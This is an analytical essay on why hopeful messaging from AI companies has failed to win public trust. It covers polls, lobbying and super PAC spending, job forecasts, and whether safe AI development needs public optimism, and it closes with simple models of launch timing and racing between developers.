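| The drug works | Patients who take it live no longer than those who have ordinary treatment |
| A bus driver can afford it | Insurers refuse to pay for it |

Writing the story also exposes problems that the slogan leaves out. Regulators usually want a drug tested on hundreds of people, for instance, but the drug in the story was made for a single patient. Somebody would have to change the rules, and a company that promises the cure should explain how that would happen.

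However, one patient's recovery can mislead readers, because Denise's story could be true even if nine other patients died. Only about 13% of Americans with pancreatic cancer now survive for five years, so an honest version would also say how many people diagnosed when she was will be alive in 2041. Dario Amodei's forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths has the opposite fault, since it doesn't describe what happens to any one patient. The details in a story like Denise's also give readers more to object to. Most Americans are already uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis and treatment, and some will like her story less once they know that AI designed her drug.

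### Is everyone gloomy about the future?

The limits of human imagination probably don't fully explain why people struggle to picture a good future for their society, since those limits should apply everywhere. Psychologists have found that Americans, Canadians and Europeans tend to expect good things for themselves and bad things for their countries, but people in China don't show this pattern.

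Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese anticipate their country’s future to be as bright as their personal future*, asked 226 students and 220 other adults in China to imagine specific events a week, a year and 10–15 years ahead. They randomly assigned each person to imagine either their own future or the country's, so that nobody would compare the two. Participants rated the events from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). For events 10–15 years away, the students' average rating was 5.67 for the country and 5.36 for themselves, while the other adults' averages were 5.79 and 5.74. Neither group rated the two futures significantly differently.

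These answers are from 2020, and national pride or caution about criticising the country may have raised the scores. Still, they suggest that pessimism about a shared future depends partly on where people live and what they think of it. They don't refute Orwell, because imagining a good day for China is much easier than describing a perfect society.

The wording of the question may also matter. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) cites several earlier Western studies in which people named more bad than good events in their country's future. Most of these studies asked what people were excited or worried about. A study that simply asked Americans to list future events found no bias toward either.

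### Hopeful pictures that moved people

A year before Orwell wrote his essay, Britons bought hundreds of thousands of copies of a hopeful document, William Beveridge's 1942 report on social insurance, even though it was long, official and full of tables. It named five "giants" to defeat: Want, Disease, Ignorance, Squalor and Idleness. Readers who had lived through the 1930s knew these problems from experience. Under Beveridge's plan, workers would pay a weekly contribution, and the state would support them in sickness, unemployment and old age. The Labour government elected in 1945 put much of the plan into law within three years.

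Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech of August 1963 also starts with grievances, including segregation, police brutality and a promise of equality that America had failed to honour. King then describes his dream in a series of small scenes, such as the descendants of slaves and of slave owners sitting down at the same table. He told the marchers to go home and keep working for it. But the speech did not win over the whole country. In 1966, Gallup found that 63% of Americans had an unfavourable view of King.

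The Apollo programme is a weaker example of public persuasion than its reputation suggests. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. A government agency was responsible for the programme, and the Soviet Union had just beaten America to putting a man in orbit. But for most of the 1960s, polls found that a majority of Americans did not think the programme was worth its cost. Having a single goal with a deadline helped organise engineers and money very effectively, whether or not it inspired taxpayers.

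*Star Trek* is the only one of these that shows a whole future society, though viewers see little of daily life on its peaceful Earth. Karnofsky counts it among the most successful utopias, but observes that most of the action comes from meetings with hostile civilisations, so the crew have danger, work and one another. The series also gave some viewers something to do. In the 1970s Nichelle Nichols, who played the communications officer Uhura, helped NASA recruit women and people from ethnic minorities as astronauts.

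Beveridge and King, the two with the clearest political results, each addressed a grievance their audience already knew, named who should act, and gave ordinary people a part. Apollo had a rival instead of a grievance, and most taxpayers could only watch. These features don't guarantee success, however. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, had a grievance, a Parliament to petition and millions of signatures, but Parliament still turned them down.

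Some experimental evidence suggests that a vision of the future motivates people more when they can see a part for themselves in it. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) prompted people to think about a green utopia or a science-fiction one. People who liked the green utopia tended to become more willing to work for social change, and they also did more towards it. The science-fiction utopia went with low motivation even among people who liked it. The green utopia gave people a stronger sense that they could take part, which predicted the rise in motivation.

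These experiments predate ChatGPT and were not about AI, but they point to a weakness in Denise Kowalski's story. Other people and a machine cure her, and the story doesn't show readers who like the ending how they could help bring it about. A better version might include the volunteers who joined the trial of the blood test, or the voters who made insurers pay for the drug.

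## Why have the companies not been believed?

A hopeful story about AI will persuade few people if they distrust the company telling it, and about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People mostly doubt the good news, while the leaders' warnings match public opinion quite closely. Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many worry that it could threaten human survival.

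Altman says the benefits of AI are real but the industry has described them badly. Others blame mixed messages, because company leaders say AI may kill everyone and then race to build it. Some blame a conflict of interest, in which the companies' owners gain while workers and people living near data centres lose out. A few think the leaders have just described a frightening technology accurately. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

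| Explanation | What should change people's minds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor communication | A clearer account of the benefits | People know what the companies promise and still dislike AI |
| Mixed messages | Leaders stop warning, or stop racing | People were just as worried before the warnings |
| Conflict of interest | Workers and neighbours get a share of the gains, or a say | People who gain from AI dislike it as much as people who lose |
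| Accuracy | The danger itself falls | People who think catastrophe unlikely are just as hostile |

### Poor communication

Altman wants the industry to change its pitch as well as deliver it better. Free Press Journal reports that he wants developers to stop offering cures and cheap goods in exchange for people's autonomy, and instead talk about "more power and personal freedom". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in April 2026 that AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, according to Fortune.

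Rob Walker, who writes about marketing, makes a good case for this view in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. He asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a warning that it might destroy attention spans. Walker thinks the companies have better material to promote, such as early cancer detection and the protein research that won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but their Super Bowl advertisements offered slogans like "You can just build things". Around the time OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about the dangers of their security tools, Walker received an email suggesting he use ChatGPT to write a kind text asking to reschedule a meeting.

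Amodei chose to say little about AI's benefits, and he gives four reasons in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he said, while people could still change the risks, so talking about risks did more good. He worried that a company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist, and he thought it bad for the soul to spend too long "talking your book", a phrase investors use for promoting what they own. He disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought talk of uploaded minds and space travel put most people off and carried hidden assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

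Amodei's worry about propaganda is a problem for Altman. If praise for AI sounds like propaganda because an AI company wrote it, writing it better won't help much. Amodei's first reason now looks weaker. It makes sense if people come to value the benefits as they arrive, but Americans have used AI more each year and liked it less.

The polls also suggest that ignorance of the benefits is a small part of the problem, since most people already believe that AI companies are trying to make medical advances. Walker cites a Pew finding that 56% of AI experts expect the technology to do good overall in the long run, a much larger share than among the public. The experts may know something that the industry has failed to explain, but a conflict of interest would account for their optimism equally well, since they tend to earn their living from AI.

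### Warning and racing

A criminal complaint accuses a 20-year-old man of firebombing Altman's house in April 2026 and then threatening to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman responded in a blog post, calling fear of AI "justified" and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* condemned the attack but asked who had escalated the rhetoric. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had also compared the effort to build it to the Manhattan Project. Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but the quotations are Altman's own.

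Capital Brief also quotes two remarks by Altman. In 2015 he told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. This may have been a joke, but it illustrates the mixed message of warning about AI while promoting it. In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

Amodei is open to the same complaint, because he warned about AI while his company was using it to build more AI. In his January 2026 essay, he doubted whether humanity was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported that AI was then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models.

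Leaders who warn about AI while racing to build it can argue that if someone will build dangerous AI anyway, it's better for careful people to be among those in front, where they can do safety research and influence the rules. This argument is coherent, but it depends on the public believing that the speaker is one of the careful people, and every company can say that about itself. Someone who trusts none of them will hear only that the danger is real and that nobody intends to stop.

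Even so, mixed messages probably didn't create most of the distrust. Americans named job loss as a main reason for concern in 2021, before the best-known warnings. People in many other countries can see the same statements and worry less. Zuckerberg has complained about predictions of doom rather than making them, but he still met a good deal of suspicion when he published his own vision. That suspicion came mostly from journalists and campaigners, who may not be typical of the public.

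### Is doom a sales pitch?

Some people think the warnings are advertising. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may impress investors and large customers.

Altman made this accusation against Anthropic in April 2026, just after it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited it to selected organisations. He compared this to telling people you were about to drop a bomb on them and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was built on fear and on the idea that a small elite should control AI. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote,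 according to Platformer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the memo caricatured Anthropic and that such attacks encourage tribalism when the companies need to cooperate on safety.

There is decent evidence that the danger was real. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in decades-old open-source software. People who weren't selling Mythos took the danger seriously. Platformer also reports that Trump administration officials urged Wall Street banks to test it and that British financial regulators were hurrying to assess the risks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who pioneered modern AI, called for urgent international cooperation over it, according to Fortune. Soon after Altman's jibe, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, as Fast Company Middle East points out. The simpler explanation is that both companies had built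 something criminals would want, though a cynic could say that OpenAI was copying a successful marketing tactic.

The timing of the earliest warnings also counts against the charge. Musk said "we are summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman wrote about AI's threat to humanity in 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT. They may have wanted attention or investment, but neither had an AI model to sell at the time.

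Some of the warnings have come from people acting against their employers. In June 2024, current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. Time reported their complaint under the headline *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024). If the companies were exaggerating the danger to sell products, their staff would have had little reason to accuse them of hiding it.

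Warnings may still help sales to some buyers. A bank might pay more for a security tool because its maker calls it dangerous, while the bank's customers only become more frightened. That would explain how warnings could help Anthropic's business but hurt the industry's reputation. A warning can be sincere and accurate as well as profitable, but most people can't test a model like Mythos themselves, so they have to judge the company's motives instead.

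### Who gains and who pays

J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks the companies have mistaken an accountability problem for a public relations problem. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026), he argues that the benefits go to billionaires while communities absorb the costs. The companies trained their systems on people's books, art and music without permission, told workers that their jobs were at risk, and treated regulation as a threat. Branch says they then acted bewildered when the public didn't applaud.

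His description of the relationship as "purely extractive" goes too far. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without paying, and OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so for now its investors are paying for many people's help with homework and spreadsheets. The owners have gained mostly through the value of their shares.

But Branch is right that the burdens fall unevenly. Suppose a company builds a data centre beside a small town. The residents get the same chatbot as everyone else in the country, but they may also get higher electricity bills, a strained water supply and years of construction. For them, it would be best if the company built somewhere else. Lowering their electricity bills might change that, but describing AI's benefits won't, however well the company does it, because residents get those benefits wherever the data centre is.

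Wealthier people expect more benefit from AI in their daily lives, which is consistent with a conflict of interest. But this could also be because they know more about AI or are more hopeful in general.

Companies and the public also want different laws. Altman wrote in April that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer compares this with how OpenAI has responded to attempts to regulate AI. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for frontier AI companies. The governor vetoed the bill. While California was considering SB 53, a transparency bill, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported it. OpenAI was investigating whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits, but the episode made the company appear to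 be intimidating a critic.

Anthropic has supported tighter rules than OpenAI, so the industry isn't united on regulation. Most voters probably don't follow the difference, and those who do will see two AI companies accusing each other of bad faith.

In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He meant harms such as misuse, scams and hacks, and argued that the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). This was unusually frank, and the general principle is hard to dispute, because people accept some harm from cars and medicines too. But someone who loses their savings to an AI scam doesn't receive the benefits that outweigh the loss. Altman also runs a company that profits from the bargain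 he proposes, so people have good reason to ask who will bear the harm.

### When the truth is frightening

AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic answered Altman's complaint with the simpler explanation that the future with AI may turn out to be very good or catastrophic, so people who describe it honestly will frighten others.

Altman's own example shows the difficulty. A dying person might gladly take a medicine that cures three patients in four and kills the fourth, but a healthy person would refuse it. Many Americans are in roughly the healthy person's position, since they live fairly comfortably and didn't ask for AI. If AI developers believe there's a 25% chance of destroying the world, describing the other 75% won't reassure many people, and it shouldn't. The only honest way to make the offer attractive is to reduce the risk.

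Events since the spring have mostly made such fears look more reasonable. On 3 September, in the same week that Altman criticised the industry's messaging on television, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (Allen, 2026) reported that some of the most powerful people in AI expected more ominous behaviour from AI systems within weeks or months, a prediction unlikely to improve the industry's image.

Taking company leaders at their word would explain the public's fear better than its scepticism, since people would then believe in the cures as well as the catastrophe. But people generally give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. When a company says its product may be dangerous, listeners think it probably wouldn't say so unless it were true, but when it says the product may cure cancer, they remember that it has something to sell. This may be why the accusation that the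 warnings are marketing matters so much. If people came to believe it, they would have no reason to trust the warnings either.

Company leaders disagree with each other, so they can't all be right. Zuckerberg expects more jobs, while Amodei expects many to disappear. People can reasonably conclude that nobody knows, which gives them good reason to be cautious about AI but little reason to be hopeful.

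### The job warnings so far

Amodei's best-known warning about jobs is specific enough to check. In May 2025, when American unemployment was a little over 4%, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His warning is much milder than the prediction Altman mocked, that half of all jobs would disappear within a year, because it covers far fewer jobs and the five years don't end until May 2030.

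Studies from 2026 find some effects in the direction that Amodei predicted, though much smaller ones:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number of people working in them has not clearly fallen, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026).
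- In Canada, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had cut hiring broadly. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) notes that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must be part of the cause.

Amodei could still be right despite these results, because he gave himself five years and AI has improved quickly. His scenario would also start with a gap in employment among young people in certain jobs. But that gap is a long way from 10–20% unemployment, and some of the young people missing from exposed jobs may have found work elsewhere.

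Altman's reassurances have not done better. In August 2025 he said that young people are the best at adapting to changes in work, and that he worried more about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain, according to Fortune (2025), but in the American study, the young are the ones who have fallen behind. Altman also said on David Senra's podcast that he had expected disruption to follow very quickly after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but "the economy just has so much inertia", as quoted by Windows Central. Earlier in 2026 he said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a job apocalypse, while predicting in other appearances that whole categories of jobs would disappear, according to Free Press Journal.

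Between them, the two men have said that AI will soon take young people's jobs, that young people will be fine, that the apocalypse hasn't come, and that it's still on its way. Each statement is defensible in context, but together they don't help a 22-year-old choose a career. Opinion of AI has fallen furthest among adults under 30.

### Benefits that few people can feel

The promises have started to come true in science, but mostly in areas where the public can't feel the effects. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size, a question computer scientists had worked on for decades. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains the result. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture,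 a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Few people can appreciate these extraordinary achievements directly, and some of those who can have mixed feelings. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI can solve such problems but says that mathematicians' real goal is understanding.

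Protein design is closer to what the public wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins. About 11% of the designs showed signs of attaching to their targets in the laboratory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, so this is a useful early step. But patients have not benefited yet, and researchers would still have to show that such a protein is safe, does something helpful once attached, and helps patients live longer or feel better.

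Amodei's own theory predicts that AI's medical benefits will be delayed, because experiments and trials are slow. A company that wants AI to do a junior analyst's work needs only software. If he is right, AI will disrupt office jobs well before it cures many diseases. People would then feel the harms first, even if the benefits were eventually much larger, and they would be describing their experience accurately when they told pollsters that AI was doing more harm than good.

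The benefits people can feel today are convenient but small. Walker's examples are meeting summaries, better chatbots, and pictures of yourself as a superhero. Few people would accept a serious risk to their job for those. Telling people honestly which medical results are close and which are not could help a little, but it can't make a drug arrive sooner.

### The campaigns of 2026

If poor communication is the main problem, more and better communication should improve public opinion. The industry has tried a good deal of this since the spring of 2026.

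Some of the effort went into goodwill programmes. Branch lists a Meta academy that trains tradespeople to build data centres; Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places young people in nonprofits to spread the use of AI; and a partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft to train teachers. Each programme helps some people and also supplies workers or users to the company that pays for it. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in early September technology executives were paying for a wave of advertisements in favour of data centres.

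Far more money went into politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the election spending came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and some of its investors funded one, Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million.

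*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. The networks then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despise the building of data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

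Some of the advertisements did not try to sell a future with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. Another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by the AI industry paid for both of these opposing messages, and neither was about AI. This may be an efficient way to win support in Congress, but it gives voters who find out who paid for the advertisements a new reason to distrust the industry.

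Opinion hardly moved during all this. Between March and September, the share of adults in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good fell by two points, which is well within the margin of error for polls of this size. The share who expected more good than harm stayed the same.

However, this is a poor test of Altman's theory. The data centre advertisements had barely begun by September, and most of the political money paid for messages about candidates. There was also bad news during the campaigns, including the warnings about rogue AI agents, so opinion might have fallen further without them. Altman could also argue that nobody has yet tried the message he recommends, about power and freedom for ordinary people, for long enough to judge it.

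Still, we would expect this result from the other explanations too. Company leaders kept warning about AI while racing to build it, people near data centres kept worrying about their bills, and the most capable systems became more alarming. Advertising changes none of those things. Zuckerberg's promise that energy prices won't rise near Meta's data centres would be a more informative test, because it affects people's bills as well as the message they hear. If opinion improved in those towns but not in similar ones, that would be good evidence for a conflict of interest.

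### Does reassurance make companies less open?

A company that wants to sound hopeful has a reason to keep quiet about bad news. Dresser's memo presents a positive message as a commercial advantage over Anthropic, and employees who read it might well hesitate to publish something frightening. But there is little sign so far that optimistic companies have become more secretive.

The 2024 staff letter is evidence that a company can be gloomy about AI in public and still be secretive about its own products. The staff accused OpenAI and Google DeepMind of hiding dangers only a year after the heads of both companies had signed the statement about extinction. A general warning that AI might end the world doesn't reveal how a particular model behaved in a test last month, and it carries much less legal and commercial risk than disclosing the test results would. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047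 in 2024, before its leaders began to talk about positive messages.

A company can also be open about risks while promoting its products aggressively. The technical report OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 described both the model's improved abilities and how people might misuse it to make bombs or dangerous chemicals, according to Fast Company Middle East. More recently, OpenAI paused development of a model after a security incident, and the public knew about the pause by the time Altman appeared on Senra's podcast. Altman and Amodei have both kept issuing warnings while expressing optimism.

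These examples are unavoidably biased, because outsiders can count only what companies disclose or somebody leaks. A company that became more secretive might seem, for a while, to have less to report. Rules that require disclosure would reduce that problem, but the same companies lobby to influence those rules. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would offer it legal protection in exchange for disclosure. If it agreed to publish safety reports, it would not be liable when its models cause serious harm, unless it had acted recklessly or intentionally.

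## Does safe development need public optimism?

AI companies want a hopeful public because hopeful people buy their products and tolerate data centres nearby. People who care mainly about safety want one for other reasons. They think a clear goal would help with planning, hope would keep safety researchers motivated, and a public that liked AI would ask for careful rules instead of bans. They also think rivals would be less eager to race if they expected to share the gains from AI. Most of these benefits depend on something more specific than optimism.

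### A goal to plan from

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues that people can't steer only by what they want to avoid, because "not catastrophe" covers an enormous range of futures. With a goal, they can work backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. Suppose a government wants every citizen to receive an income from AI by 2040. It has to start taxing the gains from AI before the owners of AI become too powerful to tax. A government that wanted only to avoid mass poverty might not notice that deadline.

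Alignment also requires some idea of a goal. A superintelligence that acts in the world will constantly make choices that affect people, unlike a bomb in locked storage, which is safe whatever its owners value. Developers have to decide at least whose instructions the superintelligence should follow.

But people can agree to avoid a disaster without agreeing on a goal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 while disagreeing about most other things. Someone who hopes to merge with AI and someone who finds the idea revolting can both want companies to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Asking them to agree on a future first could break up a useful alliance. A shared goal matters more for deciding who controls AI and who gets the money than for preventing a particular disaster.

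Planners can also have a goal without expecting to reach it, as Daniel Kokotajlo does with Plan A.

### Hope, and belief that action works

*Mapping Positive Visions* also says that thinking too much about catastrophe can paralyse some people, and that a positive vision can keep them engaged. This is plausible, and losing even a few good researchers would matter in such a small field. But the argument concerns the morale of specialists, which doesn't depend much on public opinion. Optimism could also keep people out of safety work, since a talented engineer who is sure that AI will turn out well has little reason to choose it over a better-paid job.

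Safety workers need *efficacy*, the belief that an available action works and that they can take it. This is different from expecting a good outcome. A woman who knows she has a high risk of stroke, and that a daily pill would lower it, will probably take the pill. She might not bother if she felt sure of her health or thought the pill was useless.

| | Believes that precautions work | Believes that precautions are pointless |
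|---|---|---|
| **Expects a good future** | Takes them and expects to succeed | Leaves things alone, since all will be well anyway |
| **Expects a bad future** | Works to improve poor odds | Gives up |

A hopeful vision of the future can encourage or discourage support for AI safety. Marc Andreessen's manifesto is extremely hopeful and treats safety work as an obstacle. Dario Amodei is nearly as hopeful about medicine, but he says the good future depends on dealing with the risks first. Readers could finish either text feeling more optimistic, but only Amodei gives them a reason to support safety measures. Experiments would be needed to measure how much such messages change people's views.

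### Careful rules or a ban

People who see nothing good in AI have little reason to prefer a rule that makes it safer over one that stops it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a government pause is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

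Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might cause a recession, after which people lose hope and see the world as a fight over limited resources. Leading companies might unite to defend themselves and push safety researchers aside. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might dismiss the next warning too. These are all possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

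American opinion only partly supports his worry. Opposition to local data centres is close to blanket refusal, and it doesn't distinguish safe AI from dangerous AI. But people evidently don't have to be optimistic to prefer careful rules. In Quinnipiac's polls, a mostly pessimistic public preferred slowing AI down to stopping it, and overwhelmingly supported safety standards. California also passed a transparency law for frontier AI companies in 2025, when far more Americans were concerned about AI than excited.

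Optimism can also help opponents of regulation. If people believe AI is about to cure cancer, any rule that slows it looks cruel. Andreessen makes roughly this argument, and his firm helps fund campaigns against state AI rules.

### When a better future is worth waiting for

A more appealing vision of the future gives people more to lose in a catastrophe, but also more to lose by waiting. A small model helps show which effect is larger.

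Suppose that developers can launch a very powerful AI system now or spend another year making it safer. The extra year cuts the chance of catastrophe by *d* = 0.02, or two percentage points. If a good future is worth *V*, this is a gain of *dV*. Waiting also has two costs:

- a fixed cost of 3, for losses that don't depend on how good the future is, such as a year of idle data centres;
- a share *k* of *V*, for the part of the good future that the delay destroys, for example because some people die before it arrives.

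Waiting therefore pays if (*d* − *k*)*V* > 3.

| Share of *V* lost by waiting (*k*) | Value of a good future (*V*) | (*d* − *k*)*V* | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.005 | 1,000 | 15 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 100 | −1 | No |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | −10 | No |

When *k* is 0.005, a brighter vision favours caution, and waiting becomes worthwhile once *V* passes 200. When *k* is 0.03, waiting is never worthwhile, and a brighter vision strengthens the case for haste. So two people can be equally optimistic about the future and disagree completely about what to do. They would need to discuss how fast safety work reduces the risk and how much a delay destroys.

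### Whose future counts

Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts everyone who might ever live. If people eventually settle other star systems, he estimates that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still puts safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That puts *k* at less than a billionth per year, so almost any real gain in safety is worth waiting for.

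In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today, who may die while they wait for superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, more than the 40 people would otherwise have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

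The more realistic choice is how long to wait. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of about eight months. It gives about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and no delay if it starts at 5%.

The eight-month answer depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that deaths are spread evenly, so 2.5% of people die each year. In that example, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, as in the small model. One in five of the people who die that year would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so *k* is about 0.02 and almost cancels the gain. But the roughly 60 million people who die each year are less than 0.8% of the people alive. At that rate *k* is about 0.006, and a year's wait is clearly worthwhile if the future is valuable. The difference shrinks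 over longer delays, because today's population gets older, but short pauses look much better than they do in his simplest model.

In Bostrom's models, a better life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch, whereas in the small model it can favour waiting. This is because waiting guarantees people in his models more ordinary life, which matters less as the alternative improves. The effect soon levels off, and he finds that a future 10,000 times better than the present leads to much the same decision as a moderately better one. Once *V* is large, the decision in both approaches depends on whether *d* is larger than *k*.

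Whether it is worth waiting for safer AI also depends on a person's risk of dying in the meantime. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so even a small gain in safety is worth the wait. An 85-year-old man has roughly a 10% chance, so safety would have to improve very quickly to justify waiting. A company that promises cures therefore gives the younger person a reason to wait and the older man a reason to hurry, unless he cares more about his grandchildren than himself.

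Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly towards very capable AI, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers can learn much more once they have the real system to test. Developers would therefore have to stop just when they are closest to the rewards of full release. He notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for a voluntary pause.

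He also says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Some readers doubt this will matter. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as vague support for going faster. The reply was that counting only existing people is just one part of a plausible moral view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but the critic may be right about how people will use it.

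### A prize that rivals can share

So far the model has had only one developer. This version adds a rival and leaves out the other downsides of waiting. If waiting a year brings a 0.3 chance of coming second, and whoever comes second keeps a share *s* of a future worth 1,000, then the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (1 − *s*) × 1,000. The gain in safety is still worth 20.

If second place keeps only 20% of the value, the expected loss from waiting is 240 and the developer will race. If second place keeps 95%, the loss is 15 and the developer will wait. The break-even share is about 93% however large the prize is, because the gain and the loss from waiting both grow in proportion to it. Promising to share the future can therefore slow this race in a way that promising an even more wonderful one cannot.

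A larger prize may help indirectly, because *s* is a share of what people value, not of the money. Someone who would receive $1 million a year if their country lost and $5 million if it won might think losing almost as good as winning. *Mapping Positive Visions* relies on this idea when it argues that abundance makes cooperation more attractive. But the argument assumes that people care more about how well they live than about their rank, and a high income would do little to satisfy a government that wants military dominance. It also assumes that rivals believe in the abundance before it arrives.

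*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same problem more carefully. Each team has a random level of skill, between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Here *e* is the level of "enmity" between teams, which corresponds to 1 − *s* in the small model.

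If teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, each has to weigh the better chance of winning that comes from taking slightly less care against the higher risk of causing a disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, these effects balance when each team's level of care is *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

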